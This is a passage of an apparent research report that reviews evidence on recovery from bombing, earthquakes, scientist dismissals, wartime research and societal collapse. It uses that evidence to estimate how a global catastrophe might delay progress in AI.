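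A global catastrophe might leave nobody able to supply damaged countries with machines and loans. National recoveries that took decades with this help would presumably take longer without it. However, part of a country's loss consists of money and skilled people moving abroad, where they remain productive. If every country were damaged, there would be fewer places to go, so this part of the loss would add little to the world total. This effect is unlikely to outweigh the loss of lenders and suppliers, but no national data can settle the question.

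Balima and colleagues compare each country at war with countries at peace in the same year. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a war, but it also removes anything that affects all countries equally. If a catastrophe halved output everywhere, the method would show no loss.

Finally, even the wars in these studies were small compared with a global catastrophe. In Federle and colleagues' data, casualties in wars between states, including the wounded, the missing and prisoners, averaged 3.5% of the population of the country where the fighting took place. A nuclear war or pandemic at the third level of the severity scale would kill at least 10% of humanity.

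## What recovered after bombing and expulsion: cities, laboratories and scientists

A war can kill people, destroy buildings, cut trade and bring down a government within a few years. National output data record the combined effect, so they cannot show whether an economy stayed poor because it lost its workers or its factories.

Economists try to separate such causes with natural experiments, which are events that hit some places and spare others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The spared places give a rough idea of how the damaged ones would have developed otherwise. A natural experiment can show whether a bombed city caught up with its neighbours, but not whether all of them ended up poorer. Comparisons of countries at war with countries at peace have the same drawback.

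### Bombed Japanese cities

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War because it was a large, temporary and easily identified shock that varied greatly from place to place. The bombing destroyed almost half of all buildings in the 66 target cities and killed some 300,000 people. Yet about 80% of the 303 cities in their data escaped almost untouched, often for reasons that had little to do with their economies. Sapporo was largely out of range. American planners left Kyoto alone because they thought destroying such a historic city might stiffen Japanese resistance. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because clouds hid the primary target, Kokura.

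Davis and Weinstein used censuses from 1925 to 1965 to follow each city's share of the population. They then tested whether cities that lost more people between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. Suppose bombing left a city's growth 30 percentage points behind that of other cities during the war. If the loss were permanent, the city would grow no faster than the others afterwards, and the coefficient linking wartime growth to later growth would be 0. If the city made up the whole loss by 1960, it would outgrow the others by 30 points, and the coefficient would be −1.

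Because population also changed during the war for reasons other than bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime population growth predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. This gives their method an advantage over the unit-root tests on national output, which have little power partly because economists cannot observe the shocks directly.

The coefficient for growth up to 1960 was −1.05, so the typical city regained its relative size within 15 years of the war's end. But some of the bombed cities may have been growing unusually fast before the war. After allowing for earlier growth, Davis and Weinstein estimated that cities had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. The 1965 estimate is imprecise enough that a quarter of the loss could have remained. Even so, the cities recovered much faster than countries typically do after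 a disaster.

Government money explains little of the recovery. Japanese regional policy favoured the countryside. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

A more serious objection is that the bombing mostly destroyed homes. In the 144 cities with any casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of residents. Most of the missing residents had fled and could return, so most cities' recoveries are evidence about losing buildings and only weak evidence about losing people. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the exceptions. The atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, according to Davis and Weinstein's data, which they consider too low. Many Japanese feared radiation and shunned the survivors, and people could have settled in nearby cities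 of similar size instead. Both cities nevertheless returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer.

Returning refugees could not have replaced the dead, so newcomers must have, and they came from a country where most people had survived. A global catastrophe would leave no such outside population. Population is also a crude measure of recovery, because a city can regain its residents without regaining its most advanced industries.

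### Why Hiroshima's centre came back

Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to natural advantages that bombs cannot remove, such as a river, a coast or flat land. These advantages matter little to AI companies, which cluster near other AI companies and their suppliers. If a place attracts companies mainly because others are already there, its recovery is less certain, because nobody gains much by returning first.

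*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) examined this possibility block by block in Hiroshima. The bomb destroyed almost every building within two kilometres of the city centre, while much of the outskirts survived. The city government estimates that 140,000 of the city's roughly 350,000 people had died by the end of 1945. The population fell to 136,518, according to a discussion of the study by Hsu (2024), also titled *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*. The old centre now had the lowest density of people and jobs in the city, and survivors could have built a new one further out, but within five years the old centre was again the main hub.

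Differences in altitude, access to water and other observable features of the land did not explain the revival of the centre. Takeda and Yamagishi then built a model in which residents choose where to live and work, moving is costly, and a neighbourhood becomes more pleasant and productive as more people live and work there. They estimated the strength of this clustering effect from data for 1955 to 1975 and checked the model against the city of 1950. The model reproduced the centre's revival only when it included the clustering effect.

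Their model has a second equilibrium, a state in which each person's choice makes sense given everyone else's, where the centre never recovers. Coming back is worthwhile if people expect others to do the same, so the site stays empty if they expect it to. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that reconstruction plans, surviving property rights, the tram network and popular stories about rebuilding may have led people to expect a recovery.

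Nobody measured those expectations in 1945, so their role is an inference from the model. People in the model also foresee the future correctly, which is a strong assumption about survivors of an atomic bomb. But expectations could plausibly matter in any industry whose firms depend on each other. A chip designer would hesitate to reopen unless it expected fabs, customers and engineers to return too, and investors might hesitate to fund any of these businesses for the same reason.

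### A lasting shift after the San Francisco earthquake

The 1906 San Francisco earthquake killed about 3,000 people, left more than 225,000 homeless and destroyed 28,000 buildings. San Francisco was the worst-hit city, but many other places near the San Andreas Fault shook about as strongly. *Shaking up the Equilibrium* (Ager, Hansen and Lønstrup, 2018) compares cities and towns in California, Oregon and Nevada by how strongly the earthquake shook them. Between 1900 and 1970, population grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly in the worst-hit cities than in those the earthquake spared. Their growth rates had not differed in this way before 1906.

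Over 70 years, a gap of 0.75 percentage points in annual growth leaves a city about 40% smaller than it would have been. But the region's population rose from about 2 million to 22 million, so a city that would otherwise have kept pace with the region would still have grown more than sixfold. By 1970 it would have reached the size it would otherwise have had in about 1955.

*How the 1906 San Francisco earthquake shaped economic activity in the American West* (Ager, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020), the published version, confirmed the lasting effect but changed the explanation. In the draft, only places with more than 2,000 inhabitants had suffered, which suggested that larger cities had lost the advantages of scale. In the final data, the effect did not depend on city size. Ager and colleagues now attribute it to disrupted migrant networks. Newcomers to the West usually went where relatives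 and friends could help them find work and housing. After the earthquake, migrants began to settle elsewhere, and they in turn attracted others. Fewer men moved to the damaged areas during the decade of the earthquake, but those already there did not leave in unusual numbers.

Takeda and Yamagishi think expectations can explain why wartime bombing so often has temporary effects while other shocks have permanent ones, since people tend to expect a return to the old pattern after a war. The age of the settlements probably matters too. Japan's cities were centuries old, whereas large-scale settlement of the American West had begun only a few decades before the earthquake. The AI industry is more like the American West. It is young, grows quickly and recruits from all over the world, so an interruption could well move it elsewhere permanently.

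That kind of move may not slow AI progress much. The migrants who avoided the damaged cities settled in other parts of the West, and the region as a whole grew enormously. Losing researchers could slow progress more.

### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable, first from German universities and later from Austrian ones. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost mainly people and others mainly buildings, so Waldinger could estimate the effect of each loss separately.

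*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), an earlier version, describes the data in detail. They cover 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, with output measured mainly by papers in leading journals. The dismissals were very uneven. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists but none of its physicists. Bomb damage to departments was close to random, because universities never appeared on the Allied target lists and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination.

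Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output varies between departments. Output was still lower in 1980, almost 50 years after most of the dismissals. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments had caught up by 1961, shortly after most universities finished rebuilding. By 1970 they may have been slightly ahead, perhaps because their new laboratories were better, but this result is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

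Waldinger also estimated that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' total output of papers in leading journals by about a third between 1933 and 1980, and that bombing reduced the total output of the departments it hit by about 6% between 1944 and 1980.

The difference in persistence is better established than the fourfold difference in size. Errors in the archive records of bomb damage tend to make the estimated effect too small. When Waldinger used a second set of records to correct for this, a 10% loss of buildings lowered output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and by 0.11 in 1961, but the effect had still disappeared by 1970. Universities could also limit the harm from bombing by sharing rooms between departments, though they could not replace lost chemists with physicists in the same way. Counting damage to all of a university's science buildings makes the effect in 1950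 about twice the original estimate.

The dismissed scientists made up 15% of physicists but had received 64% of the citations to physics papers published before 1933. Eleven of them had won a Nobel Prize or later did. Losing a scientist in the top 5% by citations lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, several times the effect of losing an average colleague.

Star scientists mattered so much because they attracted other successful scientists. After they had gone, departments hired weaker people, who in turn were less able to attract the next generation. Departments also shrank, but this explains only part of the decline. Waldinger had found earlier that the colleagues who stayed did not become noticeably less productive, so most of the lasting damage seems to have come through recruitment. The earthquake had a lasting effect for much the same reason, since in both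 cases the people who would normally have come went elsewhere.

### Scientists cut off from each other

Even when scientists and their laboratories survive, research can suffer if scientists in different countries lose contact. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the breakdown of scientific exchange in the First World War. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or admitted scientists from only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies.

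In 160 leading journals, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. Most scientists had probably never seen the new work. If they had read it and refused to cite it, citations to the enemy's pre-war papers would probably have fallen in the same way, but they did not. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two camps' research also became less similar.

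To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research at home, such as American biology. After 1914, American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison with biologists. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

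Access to the very best work mattered most. Scientists who depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than the rest.

Iaria and colleagues checked whether war work or deaths could explain the pattern. They found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers, and that the results held when they excluded chemists, the group most involved in weapons development. As with the other natural experiments, their figures are differences between groups, so they do not show that world science slowed by 30%.

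Researchers today can download a foreign paper in seconds, so a new war would isolate them as thoroughly only if it disrupted the internet or led governments to restrict access. But AI companies do not publish everything they know, and much of the rest spreads when researchers talk or change jobs. A catastrophe that closed borders could stop that spread even if every published paper remained available.

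### How far this applies to AI

These studies suggest that AI research would recover sooner from losing buildings than from losing its best people and the networks that connect them. This fits the Solow model, in which an economy rebounds from a loss of capital but not from a loss of workers. A pandemic might therefore do lasting harm even if it left every data centre intact, particularly if it killed engineers who had not passed on their tacit knowledge.

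However, the world probably lost less than the German case suggests. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities, chiefly in the United States and Britain. Waldinger measured the output of the departments they left, so their later work abroad is counted as lost. A pandemic, by contrast, would end the work of the researchers it killed.

A second difference works in the opposite direction. German departments stayed weak partly because good scientists could work somewhere better. If every AI laboratory in the world lost the same share of its staff, none would fall behind in recruiting, and the most promising survivors would have no intact laboratory to join instead. There would still be less talent overall. It is hard to say which difference matters more, because no natural experiment has removed scientists from the whole world at once.

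The finding about buildings transfers least well to AI. Waldinger cautions that science now depends much more on expensive equipment. The universities of Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover rebuilt partly by requiring students to work up to 1,000 hours, but such labour would be of little use in replacing a chip fab, one of the hardest kinds of factory to build. Losing data centres would be more like losing university buildings, at least while some survive and fabs still supply new chips, because the owners could switch their remaining chips from serving customers to research.

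A nuclear war would also kill people and destroy equipment at the same time. Departments that had lost scientists and were then bombed did somewhat worse in 1950 than the two losses added together would predict, though the extra harm was small and soon faded. But those departments could still buy equipment from undamaged factories elsewhere. People and equipment are also harder to separate in AI than they were in German physics, because AI systems now do part of the research.

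## How computing and other technologies fared through wars and depressions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has popularised a chart of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy since about 1900. It runs from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. On a logarithmic scale, the best machines of each period lie close to a smooth curve that bends slightly upwards. In a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson concluded from the chart that there is "absolutely no coupling to the economy". In his view, neither the world wars nor the Great Depression meaningfully affected the path of innovation.

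If Jurvetson is right, even a very large shock might barely delay AI, at least insofar as AI depends on cheap computing, but the chart is a poor test of his claim. Kurzweil estimates in *SingularityisNear Appendix* that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century. At that rate, a five-year standstill during the Depression would have left machines about a third as powerful as the curve predicts. That gap is small on a chart that spans many powers of ten, and estimates of the earliest machines' performance already differ by up to a factor of three.

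The chart also includes only the leading machines of each period, whichever country they came from. One country's industry could collapse without affecting the curve if another country's kept advancing.

### A break in the trend around 1944

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares how quickly 253 computing devices could do a standard set of computations. One unit of computing power is that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. Before the Second World War, the best machines had between ten and 100 units, and computing improved by about 3% a year, much like the rest of the economy. Progress became far faster in the mid-1940s, most likely from 1944, though the neighbouring years are also plausible. Over the next decade, the cost of a computation halved about every 18 months.

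The war therefore coincided with a sharp acceleration, so the smooth curve cannot prove that shocks do not matter. At first, speed improved much more than price. The typical device of the 1940s was about 94 times as powerful as that of the previous four decades, but the cost of a unit of computing power fell only by a factor of about 3.6. One would expect this if the main customers were armed forces that cared more about speed than cost.

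Nordhaus's data are much less informative about the First World War and the Depression. He warns of large errors before 1945, and he found reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance for only 12 technologies from before 1940. His regression also fits a single straight line to all the years before 1945, so it could not detect a pause of a few years in the 1930s. Manufacturers did make more calculators during the decade of the First World War, about 780,000 between 1911 and 1920 compared with 120,000 in the previous ten years.

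The Second World War may not have caused the acceleration. Progress in computing accelerated again in the mid-1980s without a world war, and by at least as much, according to Nordhaus's estimates. Progress can also slow in peacetime. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004, according to MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising.

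There may not even have been a sudden break. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six long records of how well and how cheaply people could store, transmit and process information. In all six, progress was faster than exponential, meaning that the doubling time became shorter. A smoothly accelerating curve fitted the data about as well as two straight lines with a break between them. If the acceleration was smooth, computing may have improved faster in the 1940s than in the 1920s simply because it was further along. Nagy and colleagues do not regard the breaks as technological revolutions. They also relay Jurvetson's own warning that anyone who chooses where to divide a trend can tell almost any story about it.

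Their records include only machines that beat all earlier ones, which makes catastrophes hard to see. Even if a war destroyed every computer in the world, the latest record would stand, and the only visible effect would be a longer wait for the next record.

### Whether progress depends on time or production

How long a halt in production delays a technology depends on what normally makes it improve. One rule, a generalised form of Moore's law, is that costs fall exponentially with time:

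c = c₀ e^(−at).

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, originally made a narrower prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. The other rule is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s. It relates cost to Z, the total number of units ever made:

c = c₀ Z^(−b).

Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright found that aircraft costs fell by about 20% per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent b of roughly 0.32.

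Ordinary data can rarely show which rule is correct. Both can hold if cumulative production grows exponentially, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains. Cumulative production usually does grow this way, because adding up many years of output smooths out the good and bad years. The two rules therefore give similar forecasts, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Clancy makes the same point about real data on 51 products and technologies in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*.

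Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts after a catastrophe. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every three years, costs have been falling 20% with each doubling, and then every factory closes for five years. Under Moore's law, costs when the factories reopen are the same as if they had never closed. Under Wright's law, costs start falling again from their level at the closure. If the industry reopens with lower output, it also gains experience more slowly and falls further behind its earlier path.

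The table shows how long the closure delays a 59% fall in cost from the starting level, which would otherwise have taken 12 years. Output is assumed to grow at its old rate after the factories reopen.

| Output on reopening | Moore's law | Equal parts of both | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | None | 2½ years | 5 years |
| Half | None | 4 years | 8 years |
| One tenth | None | 7 years | 15 years |

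Even the Wright's law figures may be too low after a catastrophe, because they assume that workers forget nothing and that all of them return. Moore's law implies no delay at all, which is even less plausible. In Moore's law, time is a proxy for the research, better machines and ideas from other industries that lower costs, and a global catastrophe could interrupt all of these.

### Learning in American munitions factories

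In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War to separate the effects of time and experience on costs. In peacetime, a link between high production and low cost is hard to interpret, because falling prices also attract more buyers. During the war, the government's orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

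For each product, Lafond and colleagues related the monthly change in cost to the change in experience:

Δ log c = −a − b Δ log Z.

The constant a measures improvement from time alone, and b measures the effect of experience. Both were estimated from three datasets.

| Data | Cost reduction when experience doubles | Share of total cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 14% | 33% |
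| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion.

The evidence that experience had an effect is strongest in the labour data, where the effect remains when each product is allowed its own time trend. In the contract data, the effect disappears in the same test, but that estimate is very imprecise because there are so few series. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had gained before 1940, and other plausible assumptions about it could raise the share due to time to about 70%.

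Some of the apparent learning may be the effect of investment in machinery. Factories acquired more of it during the war, and an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that this explained much of the fall in labour hours. A study of Boeing's Seattle bomber plant found that productivity stopped rising when production was scaled down, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's law, but Lafond and colleagues found no such general pattern in their larger dataset.

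A catastrophe could also slow the progress attributed to time. In the labour data, time alone reduced the hours per unit by about 23% a year. That is far faster than American manufacturing normally improves, so it probably includes the effects of wartime investment and research, which Lafond and colleagues could not measure separately by product. If a catastrophe stopped those as well as production, the delay would be closer to the Wright's law column of the table than to the middle one.

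### Why some forecasts make every shock permanent

Forecasters also have to decide whether a technology recovers from an unusually bad year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two versions of Moore's law. In one, the logarithm of cost, y, stays close to a fixed line:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t.

A bad year pushes cost above the line, but the shock e_t does not carry over, so the technology rebounds immediately. The other version is a random walk with drift:

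y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Here each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

y_t = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t),

so every past shock remains in the total for good. This is the "unit root" that economists have looked for in national output.

The price of solar modules, for example, has fallen about 10% a year since 1980. If a shock made them 20% more expensive than expected, the random walk would predict that they reach every later price milestone about 21 months late. The fixed line would predict that prices return to their old path the next year.

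Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies by using it to forecast past costs from earlier data. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the fixed line, especially over short periods. They got a better fit still when they allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year's change, which means the eventual loss from a bad year is larger than the initial one.

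This only weakly supports treating technological setbacks as delays. Many of the cost records contain just 15 or 20 observations, too few to test directly whether shocks are permanent, and most of the shocks in them were ordinary fluctuations. The model also keeps the drift μ constant, so a shock of any size can produce a delay but not a trend change or a reset. Not every technology has a favourable drift, either. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times more expensive.

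### The dispute over wartime research

During World War II, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. The work included radar, early computing, jet propulsion and mass-produced penicillin. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

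Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-started* (2020) tracks patents in each combination of county and technology from 1930 to 1970. Before the war, the combinations that would later receive money from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development followed the same trend as the others. By 1970, those with the most wartime funding were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell almost to its prewar level, but by 1960 it was ten times that level.

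Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting gains to clustering, and continued government funding does not seem to explain them. New companies formed near the wartime laboratories, and others moved in. Something like the reverse happened in German science, where departments that had lost their best scientists kept attracting weaker ones.

Some of the gain in these places came from companies moving in from elsewhere. But Gross and Sampat also found a national effect. By 1970, American patenting in the most heavily funded quarter of technologies had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting. War damage in other countries could explain some of the gap, but only if it held back electronics and other OSRD technologies more than the rest. The war seems to have changed the direction of American innovation, but it is less clear that it increased the total amount.

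The economic historian Alexander Field thinks that mobilisation for the Second World War made American manufacturing less productive. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), he calculates total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In manufacturing, it grew 3.25% a year between 1929 and 1941, a period that included the Depression. This was slower than in the 1920s but faster than in the decades after the war.

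Between 1941 and 1948, US manufacturing output grew 1.98% a year, while labour grew 1.94% and capital 3.90%. With labour weighted at 0.7 and capital at 0.3, inputs grew about 2.5% a year, so productivity fell 0.55% a year. Using these years avoids comparing a peacetime economy with one at war, since full mobilisation had not begun in 1941 and demobilisation was largely complete by 1948. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) revises the fall to 1.4% a year. From 1941 to 1945, productivity fell 5.1% a year, or almost a fifth in total.

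Field's main opponent is Robert Gordon, an economist who argues that wartime production raised American productivity permanently. In his account, manufacturers learned to work more efficiently, and "people do not forget". Field accepts that they learned a lot about building ships and bombers, but he thinks most of it was useless after the war. For instance, builders who could not get structural steel developed wooden roof supports for factories, which were of little use once steel was available again. Carmakers had stopped making cars during the war, so they learned nothing about making them.

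Wright's law helps explain how the cost of munitions could fall so quickly while manufacturing as a whole became less productive. A factory that switched from cars to aircraft gave up decades of experience with one product and had almost none with the other. The cost of making aircraft then fell steeply because it had started so high. Many factories had to switch products again in 1945.

Field's figures do not show what would have happened without the war. Growth in manufacturing productivity was already slower in the 1930s than in the 1920s, and it might have slowed further anyway. Field's figures also cover all of manufacturing, and computers were a tiny part of that. Field could therefore be right, and so could Gross and Sampat, because the war could have lowered productivity in most factories and still advanced the few technologies on which the government spent most of its research money.

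### When a shock speeds up a technology

A shock is most likely to speed up a technology when it leaves the laboratories standing and makes the state want much more of that technology. The United States met both conditions in the 1940s. Its universities and companies were undamaged, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid them to do research in their existing laboratories. Gross and Sampat note that mobilisation in the First World War had instead taken American scientists out of their laboratories.

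Intact laboratories and factories may be enough for progress to continue, though perhaps more slowly. Manufacturing productivity kept rising through the Depression without a war to drive demand. Field partly attributes this to public spending on roads, bridges and dams, which made factories more productive without funding them directly.

The case for an acceleration is much weaker. It relies heavily on one country in one war, and computing might have sped up in the 1940s anyway. The government also has to choose to support the technology. AI could be in the position of electronics in 1942 if governments saw it as a weapon, which some AI forecasts consider. If governments needed AI's electricity and engineers for something more urgent, it would be in the position of the car industry.

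Demand also achieves little without supplies. American car makers could switch to building aircraft within a few years, but few other factories could do the work of a lost chip fab. A distant war that spared the laboratories and the fabs might therefore speed AI up. A nuclear war that destroyed the main research centres could leave governments wanting AI more than ever but with hardly anyone they could pay to develop it.

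## Recovery after the collapse of whole societies

A catastrophe would reset progress only if survivors lost skills and had no neighbours to relearn them from. This has never happened to the whole world, but something like it has happened to single regions.

### Rome, the Black Death and Tasmania

Rome was probably the first city to reach a million inhabitants. It shrank to a small fraction of that size as the Western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, and it did not pass its old peak until the 1930s. Lead pollution in Greenland's ice, a rough measure of how much silver and lead people smelted, fell during the empire's decline and took centuries to recover.

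Western Europeans also largely stopped building in concrete, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. In a draft on recovery from collapse written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez dates concrete's return to 1824, when Portland cement was patented. The English engineer John Smeaton had already worked out how to make lime that sets under water in the 1750s, but even counting to then, the gap was well over a thousand years. Rodriguez attributes it to the Romans not having books as we do. This is only partly convincing, because the Roman architect Vitruvius had described the volcanic ash that made the concrete set, and medieval monks copied his text. Builders had the recipe and the ruins, but they may have lacked nearby ash and a ruler who wanted a harbour or a dome on that scale.

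The fall of Rome set back the world as a whole much less than it set back Italy or Britain. Much of what the West lost survived elsewhere. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, and scholars in Baghdad translated Greek science into Arabic and added to it. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had blast furnaces, movable-type printing, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery.

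The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, killed people but left their tools and buildings intact. It killed an estimated 23% to 60% of Europeans and perhaps a tenth of humanity. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover. No important technology seems to have disappeared, presumably because enough people survived in each trade to teach the next generation. Gutenberg was printing books about a century after the plague arrived.

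Some historians think the plague helped Europe to industrialise. Survivors inherited up to twice as much per head, and high wages gave employers a reason to want machines. But the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains disappeared within a century, and the plague also struck countries that did not industrialise for hundreds of years. Whether or not it helped, the plague is a fairly hopeful precedent for a pandemic at the third level of the severity scale. The comparison is limited mainly because a medieval village could feed itself, whereas a modern town depends on thousands of specialists elsewhere.

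Tasmania is the best-known case of people losing technology in isolation. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia, its people seem to have given up bone tools, fishing gear and fitted clothing, which people on the mainland kept. The Tasmanians still lacked these when Europeans arrived.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model of how skill passes between generations. If z is the average skill at some craft and N the number of people who learn it from one another, then in each generation z changes by

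Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies are worse than the original. The typical shortfall is α, and β is how much the copies vary. In a large group, somebody will probably outdo the teacher, through diligence or luck, and the next generation can copy that person instead. In a small group this seldom happens, so the skill decays. The minimum number of learners needed to sustain the skill is e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 4,500 if α is nine times β and about 91,000 if it is twelve times β. Tasmania's population of roughly 4,000 was below both thresholds.

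Critics doubt both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on population. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food gave a better return, in which case they lost equipment they no longer needed. The philosopher Krist Vaesen objected that people rarely copy the best person in a whole population. If children learn mainly from their parents, population size matters much less. Still, *Game-Changing Innovations* refers to other dramatic cultural losses in the archaeological record, and Rodriguez describes how people in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations.

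If Henrich is roughly right, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity would not endanger common crafts, because the 8 million survivors would outnumber the Tasmanians by 2,000 to one. The skills at risk would be rare ones that are hard to copy. Rodriguez expects survivors to lose tacit knowledge in particular while their numbers are small.

### How long societies took to become complex

The Seshat Global History Databank records what historians and archaeologists know about more than 370 past polities, century by century, over as much as 10,000 years. Nine features of these societies tend to rise together, including scale, layers of administration, and the use of writing and money, so researchers combine them into a single index of social complexity.

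Wand and Hoyer (2024), in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, lined up 23 regions by the century in which each first crossed a threshold on this index. They then fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them:

f(t) = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d))).

Complexity starts low, rises fastest partway through and then levels off. The rise took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of where it begins and ends. In their first preprint, Wand and Hoyer (2022) used 18 regions and estimated only 800 years. They advise treating the final figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

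The curve describes how long the rise took where it happened, not how likely it was. Wand and Hoyer had to drop 12 regions that never crossed the threshold, including all those in Australia and Oceania. These regions averaged only about 600 years of data, compared with nearly 6,000 for the rest, so some might have followed the same path with more time.

Complexity fell sharply at some point in every remaining region, then recovered and kept growing. This is encouraging, but most regions had help from conquerors and neighbours, who brought in part of the change. Only a few early centres, such as Egypt and the Yellow River valley, developed most of their complexity within one continuous culture.

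Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, used the 2,500 years as the middle stage of an estimate of the time from hunting and gathering to modern industry.

| Stage | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Spread of farming in the Near East; recoveries from prehistoric population declines |
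| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Wand and Hoyer's curve |
| Pre-industrial state to a rich modern country | 500 years | Share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The stages of recovery add up to about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate for the first stage has the weakest support. Most prehistoric populations took 100 to 500 years to recover from a decline, but regaining lost numbers is different from inventing agriculture. Populations that had declined more often in the past also recovered faster, which is a worrying sign for industrial civilisation because it has been through hardly any declines.

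Jehn's last stage could be much shorter. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by adopting what other countries had already developed. Jehn uses the slower figure because survivors of a global collapse would have no industrial countries to learn from. But they would have the remains of several industrial countries, and Jehn's estimate includes almost no benefit from this.

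### Rodriguez's case for a second industrial revolution

Rodriguez expects what remains after a collapse to help survivors a great deal. She starts by assuming that they have lost both farming and industry. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows, because people began farming independently in several places after the last ice age. Recovery time then depends mainly on how long industrialisation takes.

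She treats the conditions for an industrial revolution as arising at random, with the same chance every year. In her best case, they take 10,000 years on average, about as long as they took the first time. Her pessimistic case assumes that the first industrial revolution had only a one-in-ten chance of happening as early as it did, which raises the average to 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would be than their ancestors.

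| Difference from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover equipment and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology after the catastrophe | 0.9 to 1 times |
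| All combined | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing by the combined factor gives 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one.

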